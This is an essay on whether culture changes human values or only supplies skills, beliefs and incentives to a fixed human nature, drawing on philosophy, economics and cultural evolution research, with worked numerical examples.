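# Whether culture changes values or only skills on a fixed human nature

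## What it means for culture to change a value, a belief, a norm or a skill

Culture is what people learn from one another, such as how to steer a boat or how to treat a stranger. It can change quickly. Henrich (2023) notes in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that some societies grew from small communities into vast states within the last twelve thousand years. Researchers disagree about whether people have always wanted much the same things, with culture giving them only new knowledge, abilities and rewards, or whether culture has also changed some of what they want for its own sake.

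The question is puzzling because genes change much more slowly than behaviour. Recorded history covers about five thousand years, or some 170 generations, and the human genome has changed little in that time. The best-known exception is lactase persistence, a genetic trait that lets adults digest the sugar in milk. The variant behind it first appears in Central Europe 5,950 years ago, according to *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?*. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that 72 per cent of people in Germany had the trait by the Middle Ages, about the same share as today. Such cases are unusual. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) searched five regions of the world and found 31 clear signals of selection, and hardly any variants that selection had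 made universal.

Human genes have kept changing, though. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) identifies 479 places in the DNA of 15,836 ancient people where selection made a variant steadily more or less common over the past ten thousand years. The paper attributes only about 2 per cent of all change in variant frequencies to this selection. Selection also made variants associated today with higher intelligence-test scores, more schooling and higher income more common. Most of that rise happened more than two thousand years ago, and nobody knows which trait selection was favouring, since schooling and household income are not meaningful measures in a preliterate society. Even at the fastest of these rates, a little over one standard deviation in ten thousand years, the average genetic score would shift by about 0.03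 of a standard deviation in three centuries. That is far too little to explain changes such as the fall in family size and the rapid rise of feminist values as women entered paid work, which *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) gives as likely examples of economic life changing what people value.

The same question arises for AI agents that run on language models. Their weights (the parameters learned in training) often stay frozen while the text the agents read and store grows, so a lasting change in behaviour has to come through the text. The question is then whether the text changed what the agent seeks, or only its knowledge, abilities and incentives.

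### The terms

A value is something an agent seeks or avoids for its own sake, so that it still guides choice when beliefs, abilities and incentives stay equal. Bowles explains his use of aspirin by his aversion to pain and his belief that the pill relieves it. The aversion to pain is a value, but the wish for aspirin is not, because it would vanish if he learned that the pill was chalk. A liking for sweet food also fits this definition, although Freese (2008) observes that people often reserve the word "value" for basic moral wants.

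Economists usually speak of preferences, a wider term than values. Bowles (2005) defines them as whatever in a person, other than beliefs and capacities, explains what the person does. This includes habits and addictions. A smoker who wishes she didn't smoke has a preference for smoking in this sense, though it would be odd to say that she values it.

A belief is an agent's picture of how the world is, especially of which acts lead to which outcomes. A skill, or competence, is an ability that widens what an agent can do, whatever it wants. Steering by compass, for example, serves a merchant and a pirate equally well. It is also a product of cumulative culture, the knowledge and practices that people learn from one another and improve over generations. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson trace the compass from the polished magnetite spoons of Chinese diviners, through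 magnetised needles that sailors floated on water, to the European card with 32 points.

*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets out core criteria for the process, which *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* lists: behaviour varies, others pick up a variant by social learning, the variant improves some measure of performance, and the cycle repeats. The improvement criterion is easy to apply to skills, since almost everyone who uses a knife agrees that a sharper one cuts better. It is much harder to apply to values, because a change in what people want also changes how they would judge improvement.

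A norm is a rule of behaviour that a group expects its members to follow and enforces with approval or punishment. In Henrich's example, people avoid eating pigs and also learn to regard pig eaters as disgusting. People internalise a norm when they come to follow it for its own sake, even where nobody would punish them for breaking it. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes internalised norms as goals in themselves, which makes them values by the definition above. They save people the effort of weighing pros and cons each time, but make their behaviour somewhat less flexible.

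### Whether "human nature" is a usable notion

Human nature, in the sense that matters for this question, is whatever in the human mind develops without people having to learn it from others. *Human Nature*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version of this as the contrastive sense, meaning the features that remain after one subtracts culture, nurture and socialisation.

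Several theorists of cultural evolution doubt that anyone can subtract the effects of culture to find a fixed human nature. Boyd and Richerson point out that every trait of every organism, including learned traits, comes from genes interacting with an environment. Culture has also shaped human genes. Henrich argues that the spread of cooking led to smaller stomachs and weaker jaws. *The Use and Non-Use of the Human Nature Concept by Evolutionary Biologists* adds that genes and culture develop together in each child from infancy, and concludes that attempts to save the concept of human nature fail.

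Philosophers of biology object to the concept of human nature for a different reason. Lewens (2024), in *Matteo Mameli's Why Human Nature Matters*, traces the modern scepticism to David Hull, who argued in 1986 that a species is a branch on the tree of life. An animal belongs to the branch by descent, whatever its traits, so no set of traits amounts to a human essence. Most defenders of the concept now accept this and offer a looser account of human nature, though Stotz and Griffiths, in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, observe that many of them still treat it as "innate" rather than acquired.

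The definitions of human nature that Lewens reviews have quite different implications. Edouard Machery includes the properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species, and excludes any that spread purely by learning. Under this definition, it makes sense to ask whether values changed while human nature stayed the same. Cecilia Heyes includes some features that depend on learning, provided they are mechanisms underlying typical behaviour. Grant Ramsey uses the term for patterns across human lives and doesn't sort traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. If either Heyes or Ramsey is right, something people acquired through culture could be part of human nature, and it would be wrong to call human nature fixed.

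We can ask whether culture changes values without settling the dispute over the term "human nature". Boyd and Richerson themselves accept that one can ask whether *differences* in a trait come mainly from genes or from the environment. *Human nature, human culture* defends cultural evolutionists who reject the opposition between nature and culture but still rely on a distinction between genetic and cultural evolution. Suppose that people in 1700 and people today want different things for their own sake. The causal question is whether learning from others produced the difference (transmitted culture) or whether the same evolved mind responded to new circumstances (evoked culture).

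### A model of choice

A simple model shows where each kind of change enters. It is a version of what Bowles and Gintis, in *Social Preferences, Homo Economicus and Zoon Politikon*, call the preferences–beliefs–constraints model. From the actions it is able to take, an agent picks the one with the highest expected worth:

expected worth of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome, given the action × worth of that outcome) + expected reward or penalty

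A person's skills determine which actions are available, and their beliefs determine how likely each outcome seems. Enforced norms set the reward or penalty, and values determine how much the person cares about each outcome. Someone who internalises a norm minds breaking it, so the norm also affects how they value outcomes. Economists have modelled this by adding non-material terms, such as personal norms, to what an agent maximises; *Modelling social norms* discusses several of these models.

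Take an invented coastal community that can either hunt whales or net fish. A whale meal is worth 10 to its members and a fish meal 6, so they hunt. They know that the whale suffers, but they give this no weight. A generation later the community eats only fish. Here are four possible explanations:

- **Skill.** The old crews died and nobody else learned to hunt. Whale meat is still worth 10, but people cannot get it.
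- **Belief.** People think the meat is contaminated and carries a one-in-two chance of an illness worth −12. The whale meal now scores 10 − 6 = 4.
- **Enforced norm.** The authorities fine whale hunters. The fine costs 8 and they catch three hunters in four, so the meal scores 10 − 6 = 4.
- **Value.** People now count the whale's suffering, at −6. The meal again scores 10 − 6 = 4.

An observer who records only what the community eats will see fish in every case. To find the cause, the observer has to restore the old conditions and see whether people hunt whales. The table gives the score of a whale meal after each such change. People hunt whenever that score is higher than 6, the score of a fish meal.

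| What changed | Nothing put back | Hunting skills return | Tests show clean meat | Fine ends | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | not available | 10 | not available | not available | 10 |
| Belief | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Enforced norm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If every community could hunt whales, trusted the meat and feared no fine, only the one whose values had changed would still eat fish instead. A further comparison can show which value changed. Suppose a whale dies of old age and washes ashore, and everyone agrees that the meat is safe and legal. People who object only to the suffering of hunted whales can eat it, but people who have come to see eating whale as wrong in itself will not.

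### Where the comparisons get difficult

Real cases are messier than the table, partly because causes combine. Suppose the whale's suffering counts for −3 and the expected fine is also 3. The whale meal scores 4 and people eat fish. If the fine ends, the score rises to 7 and they go back to hunting. Their values have changed, but by less than the original gap of 4 between whale and fish, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the fine alone had stopped the hunting. Varying the alternative to whale would reveal the change. With no fine, this community would give up whale for any meal worth more than 7, whereas its grandparents would have required one worth more than 10.

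A change in belief can also look like a change in values. Suppose the grandparents minded suffering in any creature that could feel, but thought that whales felt nothing. Their grandchildren learn otherwise and stop hunting. Only a factual belief has changed. The grandchildren care about suffering as much as their grandparents did, even though their concern for whales looks like a new value. This is why the example stipulated that the original hunters knew the whale suffered. In real societies, researchers have to establish whether people knew this, which is often hard.

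In Cristina Bicchieri's theory, summarised in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, people follow a social norm to the extent that they believe others do. A villager following such a norm might refuse whale meat for years with no fine for eating it, then start eating it again on hearing that the neighbours had. Refusal without punishment is therefore weak evidence of a new value unless it continues after the villager hears that the neighbours have gone back to eating it.

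Bowles proposes a stricter test. If an institution has changed people's preferences, and not just their behaviour, those preferences should help to explain what they do outside that institution. Applying this test to the whale eaters would mean following families who moved to a place with no fine and no disapproving neighbours. Even that comparison may not settle the question, because incentives can affect the preferences themselves, a possibility that *Preferences, Beliefs and Behavior* (Bowles and Chen, 2025) discusses. People might care about the whale less, or more, once the state stops telling them to.

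Laboratory experiments can separate enforcement from other motives more cleanly. Bowles and Gintis describe one in which 141 college students played employers and employees for real money. An employer offered a wage and asked for a certain effort. The employee then chose how much effort to give, and more effort cost the employee more. Players were anonymous to each other, each pairing lasted one round, and shirking carried no penalty. Employees still gave more effort when the wage was higher, whereas someone who cared only about money would have given the minimum every time. They fell short of their promises in 83 per cent of exchanges, but that figure dropped to 26 per cent when employers gained the power to reward and punish.

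Those numbers show both motives. Enforcement accounts for the large drop in broken promises, but the extra effort that employees gave for good wages when nobody could punish them must have another cause. Bowles and Gintis take this to be an internalised standard of reciprocity. The experiment does not show how the students acquired that standard. They may have learned it from the people who raised them, or reciprocity may be a motive that evolved in everyone and that culture only draws on.

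## The case that human motives are fixed and culture supplies the means

If reciprocity is an evolved motive that culture only draws on, the same could be true of everything else people want for its own sake. On this view, ancient Athenians and modern Parisians have the same motives but act differently because their beliefs, skills and circumstances differ.

In the philosopher David Hume's *A Dialogue* (1751), a traveller named Palamedes describes a country called Fourli. Its most admired citizen loves a male student, married his sister, put his child to death and helped to stab a friend who had once saved his life. His neighbours praise the stabbing above everything else he has done. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the ancients, chiefly the Athenians, and that the murdered friend stands for Caesar. The narrator retorts that Athenians would have been just as disgusted by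 the French, who boast of seducing their friends' wives and fight to the death over a joke. Palamedes takes this as proof that moral judgements rest mainly on fashion, custom and law.

The narrator disagrees. He says the Rhine flows north and the Rhone flows south, yet both rise in the same mountain and gravity moves both, so only the slope of the ground differs. He explains moral differences in the same way. Some come from different beliefs. An Athenian father who left a newborn to die would say he did it out of love, because he thought poverty worse than a death the child could not yet fear. Athenians praised assassins because they saw no other way to remove a tyrant, and they would have changed their minds if anyone had proved to them how much harm assassination does. Other differences come from circumstances. People at war prize courage above the gentler virtues, and luxury that would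 ruin a Swiss encourages industry in France. Hume finds only four grounds for praise in all these cases. People admire a quality because it is useful or agreeable, either to its owner or to others.

Hume concedes more to custom than his image of the rivers suggests. He grants that early custom can bias a mind towards the useful or the agreeable, and towards qualities that benefit oneself or those that benefit society. He therefore holds fixed the list of things people care about but allows custom to change how much they care about each. Someone who gives other people's good more weight than their grandparents did, with the same beliefs and incentives, has different values in the sense defined earlier.

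Palamedes also raises a harder case. The Greek philosopher Diogenes endured hardship to toughen himself against suffering, whereas the French thinker Blaise Pascal embraced it for its own sake and tried to feel nothing for his closest relations. Both were widely admired in their own time. The narrator answers that principles that hold in ordinary life may fail for people under the influence of religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm, just as an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum. This is a very large exception, since Palamedes has just said that modern religion governs people's whole conduct, including their thoughts. A defender of fixed motives might do better to say that Pascal wanted happiness, like everyone else, but held unusual beliefs about how to obtain it in the next life.

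### Evoked and transmitted culture

Hume did not explain where the shared motives came from. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that natural selection produced them, as part of a large set of specialised mental mechanisms for tasks such as choosing a mate and cooperating. They dispute an inference they find throughout the social sciences, which is that people everywhere are born with the same nature, and a constant cannot explain a difference, so groups must differ because their members learned different things.

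Tooby and Cosmides reply with a thought experiment in which aliens replace every human being with an identical jukebox. Each jukebox holds thousands of songs, and its location, the date and the time determine which one it plays. Every jukebox in Rio would play one song and every jukebox in Beijing another. A jukebox carried from Rio to Beijing would seem to pick up the local music, even though no jukebox had learned anything from another. Shared habits within a group, and differences between groups, are therefore not enough to show that people acquired the habits from one another. Circumstances may instead evoke the differences, as Tooby and Cosmides suggest for the varying attitudes to sharing among hunter-gatherers.

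They call the jukebox an unrealistically extreme case and expect evoked and transmitted culture to work together. A drought or a war might bring out new attitudes and goals in everyone at once, and people would then learn from each other the new ideas that these made attractive. Boyd and Richerson describe a similar mixture in the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's work among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon. Fang children have to hear about ghosts from other people, but they don't have to be taught that ghosts can see and have desires, because children assume this of any being with a mind.

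With the phrase "new attitudes and goals," Tooby and Cosmides allow people's goals to vary, though they hold constant the mental machinery that produces them. If a war makes people want revenge for its own sake, their values have changed even though nobody taught them to want it. Evoked culture thus supports the claim that the motive was available in everyone all along and that learning did not create it. This claim is narrower than Hume's.

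If that claim is right, people who move should change quickly, and unrelated groups in similar conditions should come to resemble each other. Tooby and Cosmides point out that herding peoples in widely separated places share complex patterns of life, which is hard to explain if children simply copy their parents. The resemblance is suggestive, but separate groups of herders could have arrived at similar customs by trial and error and then taught them to their children.

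Boyd and Richerson object that an evolved mind cannot contain most of what people need to know. Arctic hunters built kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and could sustain 7 knots, and they passed on the method for at least 80 generations. Someone left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins would almost certainly fail to build one. This is a strong objection to treating culture in general as evoked, but a much weaker one to the idea of fixed motives. The hunters wanted food and a boat that would not sink, as anyone in their place would, and culture supplied the means to get them.

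### How a skill can look like a new taste

Music is a harder example, because learning about it seems to change what people enjoy. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, try to explain this without any change of taste. They treat a household as a small factory that uses time and skill to produce musical appreciation. In their account, people want this appreciation, and concert tickets and hours of listening are only means to it.

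In simplified form, the model has four parts:

1. **Tastes.** Satisfaction depends on appreciation, M, and on everything else the person consumes, Z. So U = U(M, Z), and this function never changes.
2. **Production.** Appreciation depends on listening time, t, and skill, S. So M = M(t, S), and a more skilled listener gets more from each extra hour.
3. **Learning.** Today's skill depends on past appreciation and on education, E. So S = h(past M, E).
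4. **Cost.** One more unit of appreciation costs π = w/MP − A. Here w is the wage the person could earn in an hour, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour yields, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by building skill.

Listening to music builds skill, and a skilled listener gets more appreciation from each hour of listening. Because appreciation now takes less time to produce relative to other pleasures, the person consumes more of it, just as a shopper buys more apples when their price falls. An observer would say that the person had developed a taste for music, but in the model the person's underlying preferences have not changed.

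More appreciation of music does not always mean more hours of listening, because each hour now yields more appreciation. Suppose a listener spends two hours a week on music and then doubles in skill, so that a unit of appreciation takes half as much time. This example ignores A for simplicity. Whether the listener then spends more or less time on music depends on the elasticity of demand, which here measures how strongly the amount of appreciation people want responds to the time each unit takes.

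| Elasticity | Appreciation before | Appreciation after | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Only the last listener spends more time on music. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that hours of listening will grow when demand is elastic enough, and that the effect will be stronger in youth. Young listeners have decades to use the skill they are building, whereas A falls towards zero near the end of life.

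Heroin is the opposite case in the model, because past use reduces the euphoria that each dose produces. Euphoria becomes more expensive, so users get less of it. If their demand is inelastic, they take more heroin to make up part of the loss. Their taste for euphoria has stayed constant but become harder to satisfy, which looks like a growing taste for the drug. The model also implies that a tax will reduce addicts' use of such a good only slightly, but will have a relatively large effect on the use of a good that becomes more rewarding with practice.

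*Demand*, a chapter on the economics of culture, cites Italian survey data that fit the account of music. People who were active in music listened to every genre, while others listened mostly to popular music. But people who already loved music were probably more likely to take it up, so the survey cannot show that skill came first.

Stigler and Becker extend the argument to custom. When an economy develops, the young usually change their ways more than the old. In Stigler and Becker's explanation, older people have spent decades acquiring skills for the old conditions and have few years left to benefit from new ones. This explanation doesn't require a difference in tastes, such as the attraction to novelty that people often attribute to the young.

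### Culture as a repertoire

The sociologist Ann Swidler (1986), in *Culture in Action*, also emphasises skills over values, though she is not a nativist and does not claim that tastes are constant. She compares culture to a tool kit of habits, skills, styles, stories and rituals. People use it to build "strategies of action", general ways of organising a life, such as relying on relatives or selling one's skills in a market. One strategy can serve many goals.

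Swidler's first example is a dispute about poverty. The anthropologist Oscar Lewis thought that slum children absorbed the values of a separate subculture by the age of six or seven. Swidler notes that in repeated surveys poor young people said they valued education and intended to go to college. If someone asked one of them why he was not pursuing a middle-class career, she suggests, he might answer "Who, me?" rather than say he did not want that life. He lacks the manners and know-how that such a career requires, and the ability to tell how well he is doing in it. The surveys are weaker evidence than they look, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that education matters. They don't show how much poor or middle-class people would give up for it.

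Swidler's second example is the Protestant ethic. Max Weber argued that early Calvinists disciplined themselves to find proof that God had saved them. The discipline survived in Benjamin Franklin's secular ethic long after that goal had stopped motivating it.

Swidler disagrees with Hume and with Stigler and Becker because she thinks that goals change more easily than styles of action, and that people come to value the goals their skills suit. A young man skilled at reading loyalty and threats on the street may come to put his group above his own advancement. Swidler gives good reasons to think that culture supplies the means, but she casts doubt on the idea that the ends stay fixed. She also allows that in unsettled times, such as the rise of a new religious movement, an explicit doctrine can directly govern what its followers do.

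She proposes a test using immigrants. If culture works mainly through skills, old people and people from closed-off communities should stay traditional longest, because retraining is hardest for them. If it works mainly through values, the most advantaged immigrants should hold out longest, because they have the most resources to protect what they care about. The comparison by age matches Stigler and Becker's prediction, but it is ambiguous because old people have also had longer to become attached to their values. Comparing richer and poorer immigrants of the same age would be more informative.

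### Whether the claim is empty

Callahan (2001), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a commentary that shares Stigler and Becker's title, points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now would ordinarily say his tastes had changed. He accuses the two economists of ruling out such changes by definition. The problem is more serious for broader motives. Stigler and Becker say that people follow fashion to gain social distinction, so the same constant desire explains why women once bought bustles and why they stopped. If motives are described as broadly as "distinction" or "status", a knight who seeks glory in battle and a monk who seeks a reputation for humility want the same thing. A desire for "belonging" can similarly explain almost any custom.

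The bare statement that some underlying function stayed constant rules nothing out, because such a function can be constructed for any history of changing values. Suppose that people in 1700 chose according to one set of values, U₁(x), and people today choose according to another, U₂(x). We can define a larger function V(x, s), where s records a person's upbringing, and let V equal U₁ for the old upbringing and U₂ for the new one. V is then the same function in both periods. In the same way, the community that came to mind the suffering of whales could be described as having always wanted "decency", with its upbringing determining how much eating whale detracted from it.

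Some later work in this tradition comes close to such a move. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, adds stocks of personal and social capital, which past experience and social influence build up. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, models virtue as a form of human capital, a tool rather than a taste. That model may fit a merchant who is honest because honesty brings customers. It fits much worse for a merchant who stays honest at a loss when nobody could find out, because calling his honesty capital would only rename the value.

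Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and describe it as both trivial and demanding. They defend it on practical grounds. An economist who accepts it cannot invent a change of taste when an explanation becomes difficult, and has to keep looking for a change in price, income or skill, which other people can then check.

The defence works when researchers can measure the supposed cause separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. An experimenter could give music lessons to a randomly chosen half of a group, test everyone's ear and record how much they listened afterwards. Stigler and Becker note that economists can estimate the elasticity of demand independently, from responses to changes in the cost of time and goods. With that estimate, the model would predict whose listening should rise, and the prediction could be wrong. The explanation can't be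 tested if the only sign that people have acquired more "decency capital" is that they have stopped eating whale.

Explanations that appeal to changed values can meet the same standard. Economists often complain that differences in preferences explain everything and therefore nothing, but Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, replies that this is true only if no evidence constrains claims about preferences. Bowles's test of whether preferences carry over outside an institution can supply such evidence. Researchers have good reason not to assume that tastes changed, but declining to assume it is not evidence that tastes stayed the same.

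Pascal's hardships show where a broad description of motives stops being useful. If he wanted only eternal happiness, he would have given them up if he had become convinced that they earned no reward. Pascal can no longer be tested, but researchers could follow monks who lose their faith. If some of them kept to the same hardships with no hope of heaven and nobody watching, a defender of fixed motives might say that they were seeking self-respect. But if self-respect means living up to whatever standards the monastery taught them, then the monastery has changed what they seek for its own sake.

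## The case that culture forms values, wholly or within evolved limits

If a monastery can give adults new ends, families and schools can probably do more, because they start much earlier. Writers who think culture forms values disagree about how much evolution contributes. On the strong version of the view, people evolved no part of the mind specifically for morality, and each society builds moral values out of general abilities to learn, feel and reason. On the limited version, evolved dispositions make some values easier to acquire than others, and culture determines what those values apply to and how much each one matters.

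### Learning to like chilli

Learning can reverse an inborn aversion, as it does with chilli. Chilli burns because it sets off pain receptors in the mouth, and young children dislike it, as do most other mammals. The psychologists Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied chilli eaters in a Mexican village and in the United States in 1980. Village children ate small amounts at family meals and gradually came to like it. Regular eaters were only slightly less sensitive than other people and enjoyed the burn itself, so numbness does not explain their liking. The village's dogs and pigs ate chilli in scraps without coming to prefer it, so exposure alone does not seem to be enough.

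A liking for the burn is a value in the sense used here, since people seek it for its own sake. Stigler and Becker could reply that chilli eaters have only learned to get an old pleasure from a new source. Rozin himself suggests that eaters enjoy a danger they know to be harmless, as people do on a roller coaster, which gives that reply some support. But adults still seek a sensation they avoided as children. The change also has to be repeated in each generation, because the children of chilli eaters also start out disliking the burn.

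### Morality without a moral faculty

In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz defends the strong version for moral values. He counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through mental mechanisms dedicated to it. Pigeons can learn to play toy pianos through a general ability to learn from rewards. Circus fleas seem to play catch because the trainer coats the ball in a chemical that they instinctively push away. Neither behavior has a mechanism dedicated to it, and Prinz thinks human morality likewise came from both general learning and instincts that serve other purposes.

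On his account, someone who thinks an act is wrong is disposed to feel guilt or shame when doing it and anger or disgust when others do it. Four ordinary capacities are enough to produce these attitudes: non-moral emotions, such as fear of losing a parent's love; emotions about one's own emotions; the ability to take another person's point of view; and some social habits, such as returning favours. A child whose parents scold her for hitting comes to feel bad about hitting. When she sees one stranger hit another, she imagines being the victim and gets angry on the victim's behalf. Later she may feel guilty about not having felt guilty.

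This account has to explain why every known society has a morality. Prinz answers that every society faces the same problem, which is that clever people notice opportunities to cheat and steal. A group may fall apart if it doesn't make its members feel bad about cheating and stealing. Similar minds facing the same problem will arrive at similar solutions, much as people everywhere have made clothing and weapons.

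Prinz doubts that a ban on harming others is universal, though it looks like the best candidate for an innate rule. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from another village. Other societies have allowed harm for punishment, conquest or fun. Prinz says that if the rule is only "avoid harm unless there is an overriding reason", it is empty, because any verb could replace "harm". This goes too far, because people who demand a reason for killing a neighbour but none for singing are treating the two acts differently, and one can investigate whether people everywhere do so.

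Prinz also considers Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, once punished him for no reason after two hours of good work. Victor usually accepted punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand, which Itard called proof of a sense of justice. Prinz points out that Itard had spent a long time punishing Victor for theft, and that rats also react violently when punishment suddenly replaces an expected reward, so the episode doesn't show whether Victor felt wronged or only startled.

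Prinz accepts that people have several inborn values. They enjoy company, dislike seeing distress and tend to favour those who have favoured them. He denies only that these values are moral. Even the strong version therefore allows for inborn values, and much of its disagreement with the limited version is about how tightly these values restrict the moralities people can learn.

### Which parts of normative behaviour are learned

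In *Is Morality a Gadget?*, Cecilia Heyes (2019) distinguishes three sources of the information that shapes a child's morality. Nature is information that genes carry, nurture is what children learn from their own experience of the world, and culture is what they learn from other people who already know it. The Arctic hunters who built kayaks relied on culture in this sense.

Nurture and culture are easy to confuse in morality because both can involve a child watching people. A child who notices that her brother cries when she takes his toy has learned something about him. If she picks up from her mother's angry tone that taking toys is wrong, she has learned from her mother, even if her mother did not mean to teach her anything. Only this second, cultural kind of learning lets moral values pass down the generations and change. Heyes admitted in 2019 that after a year of reading she still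 did not know how much of morality is learned this way, partly because researchers so often treated early development as a sign of innateness.

Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, gives a fuller answer for norms in general. She divides normative behaviour into compliance (acting as one's group approves), enforcement (reacting positively to approved behaviour and negatively to forbidden behaviour), and commentary (saying what people ought to do).

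Compliance and enforcement begin, she thinks, with simple processes that people inherit genetically and share with many other animals. None of these processes evolved for norms. A Victorian child, for example, had to stand whenever an adult came in. At first she stood because adults smiled at her for it. After many repetitions, standing up in that setting felt pleasant in itself, and she no longer needed the smiles. By the earlier definitions, an incentive has produced a value, through the same kind of learning that teaches a rat to press a lever. Early enforcement can be even simpler. Unfamiliar behaviour makes a child uneasy, and she reacts in an unfriendly way, which discourages the behaviour whether or not she intended it to.

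Commentary needs language and rules that people can state. Heyes argues that children use general reasoning and an understanding of other minds to build the ability to think about what one "ought" to do, mostly through conversation. She calls this ability a cognitive gadget, meaning a specialised way of thinking that people inherit culturally, as they do reading. It lets children interpret a vague discomfort as guilt or righteous anger. In her account, genes contribute modest adjustments, including better memory, more attention to faces and voices, and a stronger response to social rewards.

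Some of her evidence is suggestive. Chinese children begin at about three to reward people they saw helping others, and German children at about five. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of conversations with parents and peers predicts how moral reasoning develops. But parents who talk thoughtfully with their children also give them their genes, so this correlation cannot separate cultural from genetic inheritance. Moral reasoning is also a skill, so a teenager who gets better at discussing dilemmas may still care about the same things as before.

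### Evolved dispositions that culture revises

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich agree with Heyes that people learn the content of norms from each other. They add that this learning changed human genes over a long period. In *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* (2012), Richerson and Henrich argue that competition between groups with different cultures helped shape the innate part of human social psychology.

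In this proposed process, gene–culture coevolution, people copy those around them, so members of a group become alike while neighbouring groups stay different, even when many people migrate. Groups whose norms help them cooperate grow at the expense of others. Inside such a group, people who keep breaking the rules lose allies, mates and food. Over enough generations, selection spreads genes that make people quick to pick up local norms and inclined to care about them, much as dairying spread the lactase variant by making it useful. On this account, people inherit a readiness to acquire values, along with what Richerson and his colleagues call social instincts, such as sympathy and loyalty to one's own group, and they learn the rules from their culture.

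Heyes objects that these theorists show why norms mattered but then assume that the resulting selection pressure changed genes. If culture already passed on normative thinking easily and reliably, a mutation with the same effect would have brought little advantage. Her critics reply that any skill so important for so long should have become partly instinctive. She tests this idea on the fear of snakes, a standard example of an instinct that prepares animals to learn. People notice snakes more readily than flowers, but what they learn about snakes fades at the same rate as what they learn about flowers and responds just as well to instruction. She concludes that evolution has changed what people attend to but not how they learn.

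She may concede more in this reply than she intends. If children readily notice faces, voices and approval, some values will still be easier for them to learn than others, which is the limited version's claim.

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues, describes the starting point in more detail. In its best-known form, the theory holds that people everywhere are prepared to care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt and Graham borrow a comparison from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who likens the newborn mind to the first draft of a book, which genes write and experience revises. "Innate" here means organised in advance of experience, not fixed. One society may develop the concern with purity into hundreds of rules about food and sex, while another reduces it to almost nothing. Hume also thought that custom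 could change how much weight people give to different goods, but in moral foundations theory culture can attach the old concerns to new objects too, so that someone might die for a flag.

Prinz replies that the variation is too open-ended for a small set of inborn domains to explain. There are countless ways to arrange a hierarchy and countless rules about suffering, and children could learn the domains too. Heyes disputes another claim the theory relies on, that people evolved to automatically share the feelings they see in others. She describes a 1982 experiment in which adults playing a game saw another person grimace while they smiled, or the reverse. After only 16 such occasions, they tended to grimace at smiles and smile at grimaces. The experiment shows that the response is easy to retrain but not where it came from, since an inborn first draft that experience revises should also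 be easy to retrain.

### How following a norm becomes a goal

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, modelled how a capacity to follow norms for their own sake might evolve. In their simulations, people decide whether to contribute to a group project, such as a hunt or a defence, whose benefits everyone shares. They can also punish members who don't contribute. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, later used the same rule for choosing, which without their additions is:

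u = (1 − η)π + ηvx

Here u is the worth of an action to the person, π is its material payoff, and v is the value of contributing under the norm. The variable x is 1 if the person contributes and 0 otherwise. The important term is η, which measures how far the person has internalised the norm, from 0 for someone who cares only about material gain to 1 for someone who follows the norm however much material payoff they lose.

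Suppose that contributing leaves someone worse off by L. The rule implies that this person will still contribute if η is greater than L/(L + v). Punishment reduces L, because people who don't contribute now lose something too. In the invented figures below, L is 0.75 without punishment and v is 1.

| Expected penalty for not contributing | Net loss from contributing (L) | η needed to contribute |
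|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These thresholds matter because the simulated populations start out almost entirely selfish. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024), which re-ran and extended the 2017 model, began with every η between 0 and 0.05. In the example, such a slight concern for the norm would never lead anyone to contribute without punishment, but it would be enough to make some people contribute under a heavy penalty.

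Within a group, people who care less about the norm keep more for themselves and leave more offspring, which lowers η. But groups with more contributors are more likely to survive and multiply, which raises it. Half of each group's members move elsewhere every generation, so genes alone could hardly keep the groups different. But differences in behaviour can persist because newcomers adjust to the people around them.

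Kido and Takezawa simulated 121 combinations of norms for 30,000 generations each. When the norm favoured punishing free riders, the strength of internalisation, η, settled between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80 per cent of people contributed. When the norm strongly favoured contributing itself, internalisation tended not to evolve, and in one such case only about 3 per cent contributed. This is probably because people who contribute out of conviction are easy to exploit, whereas people who punish out of conviction deter exploitation. Gavrilets and Richerson also found that promoting contributions alone did little. Their simulated populations usually ended up with intermediate levels of internalisation, though some also contained a few people who would sacrifice almost anything for the group and a few who were unaffected by norms.

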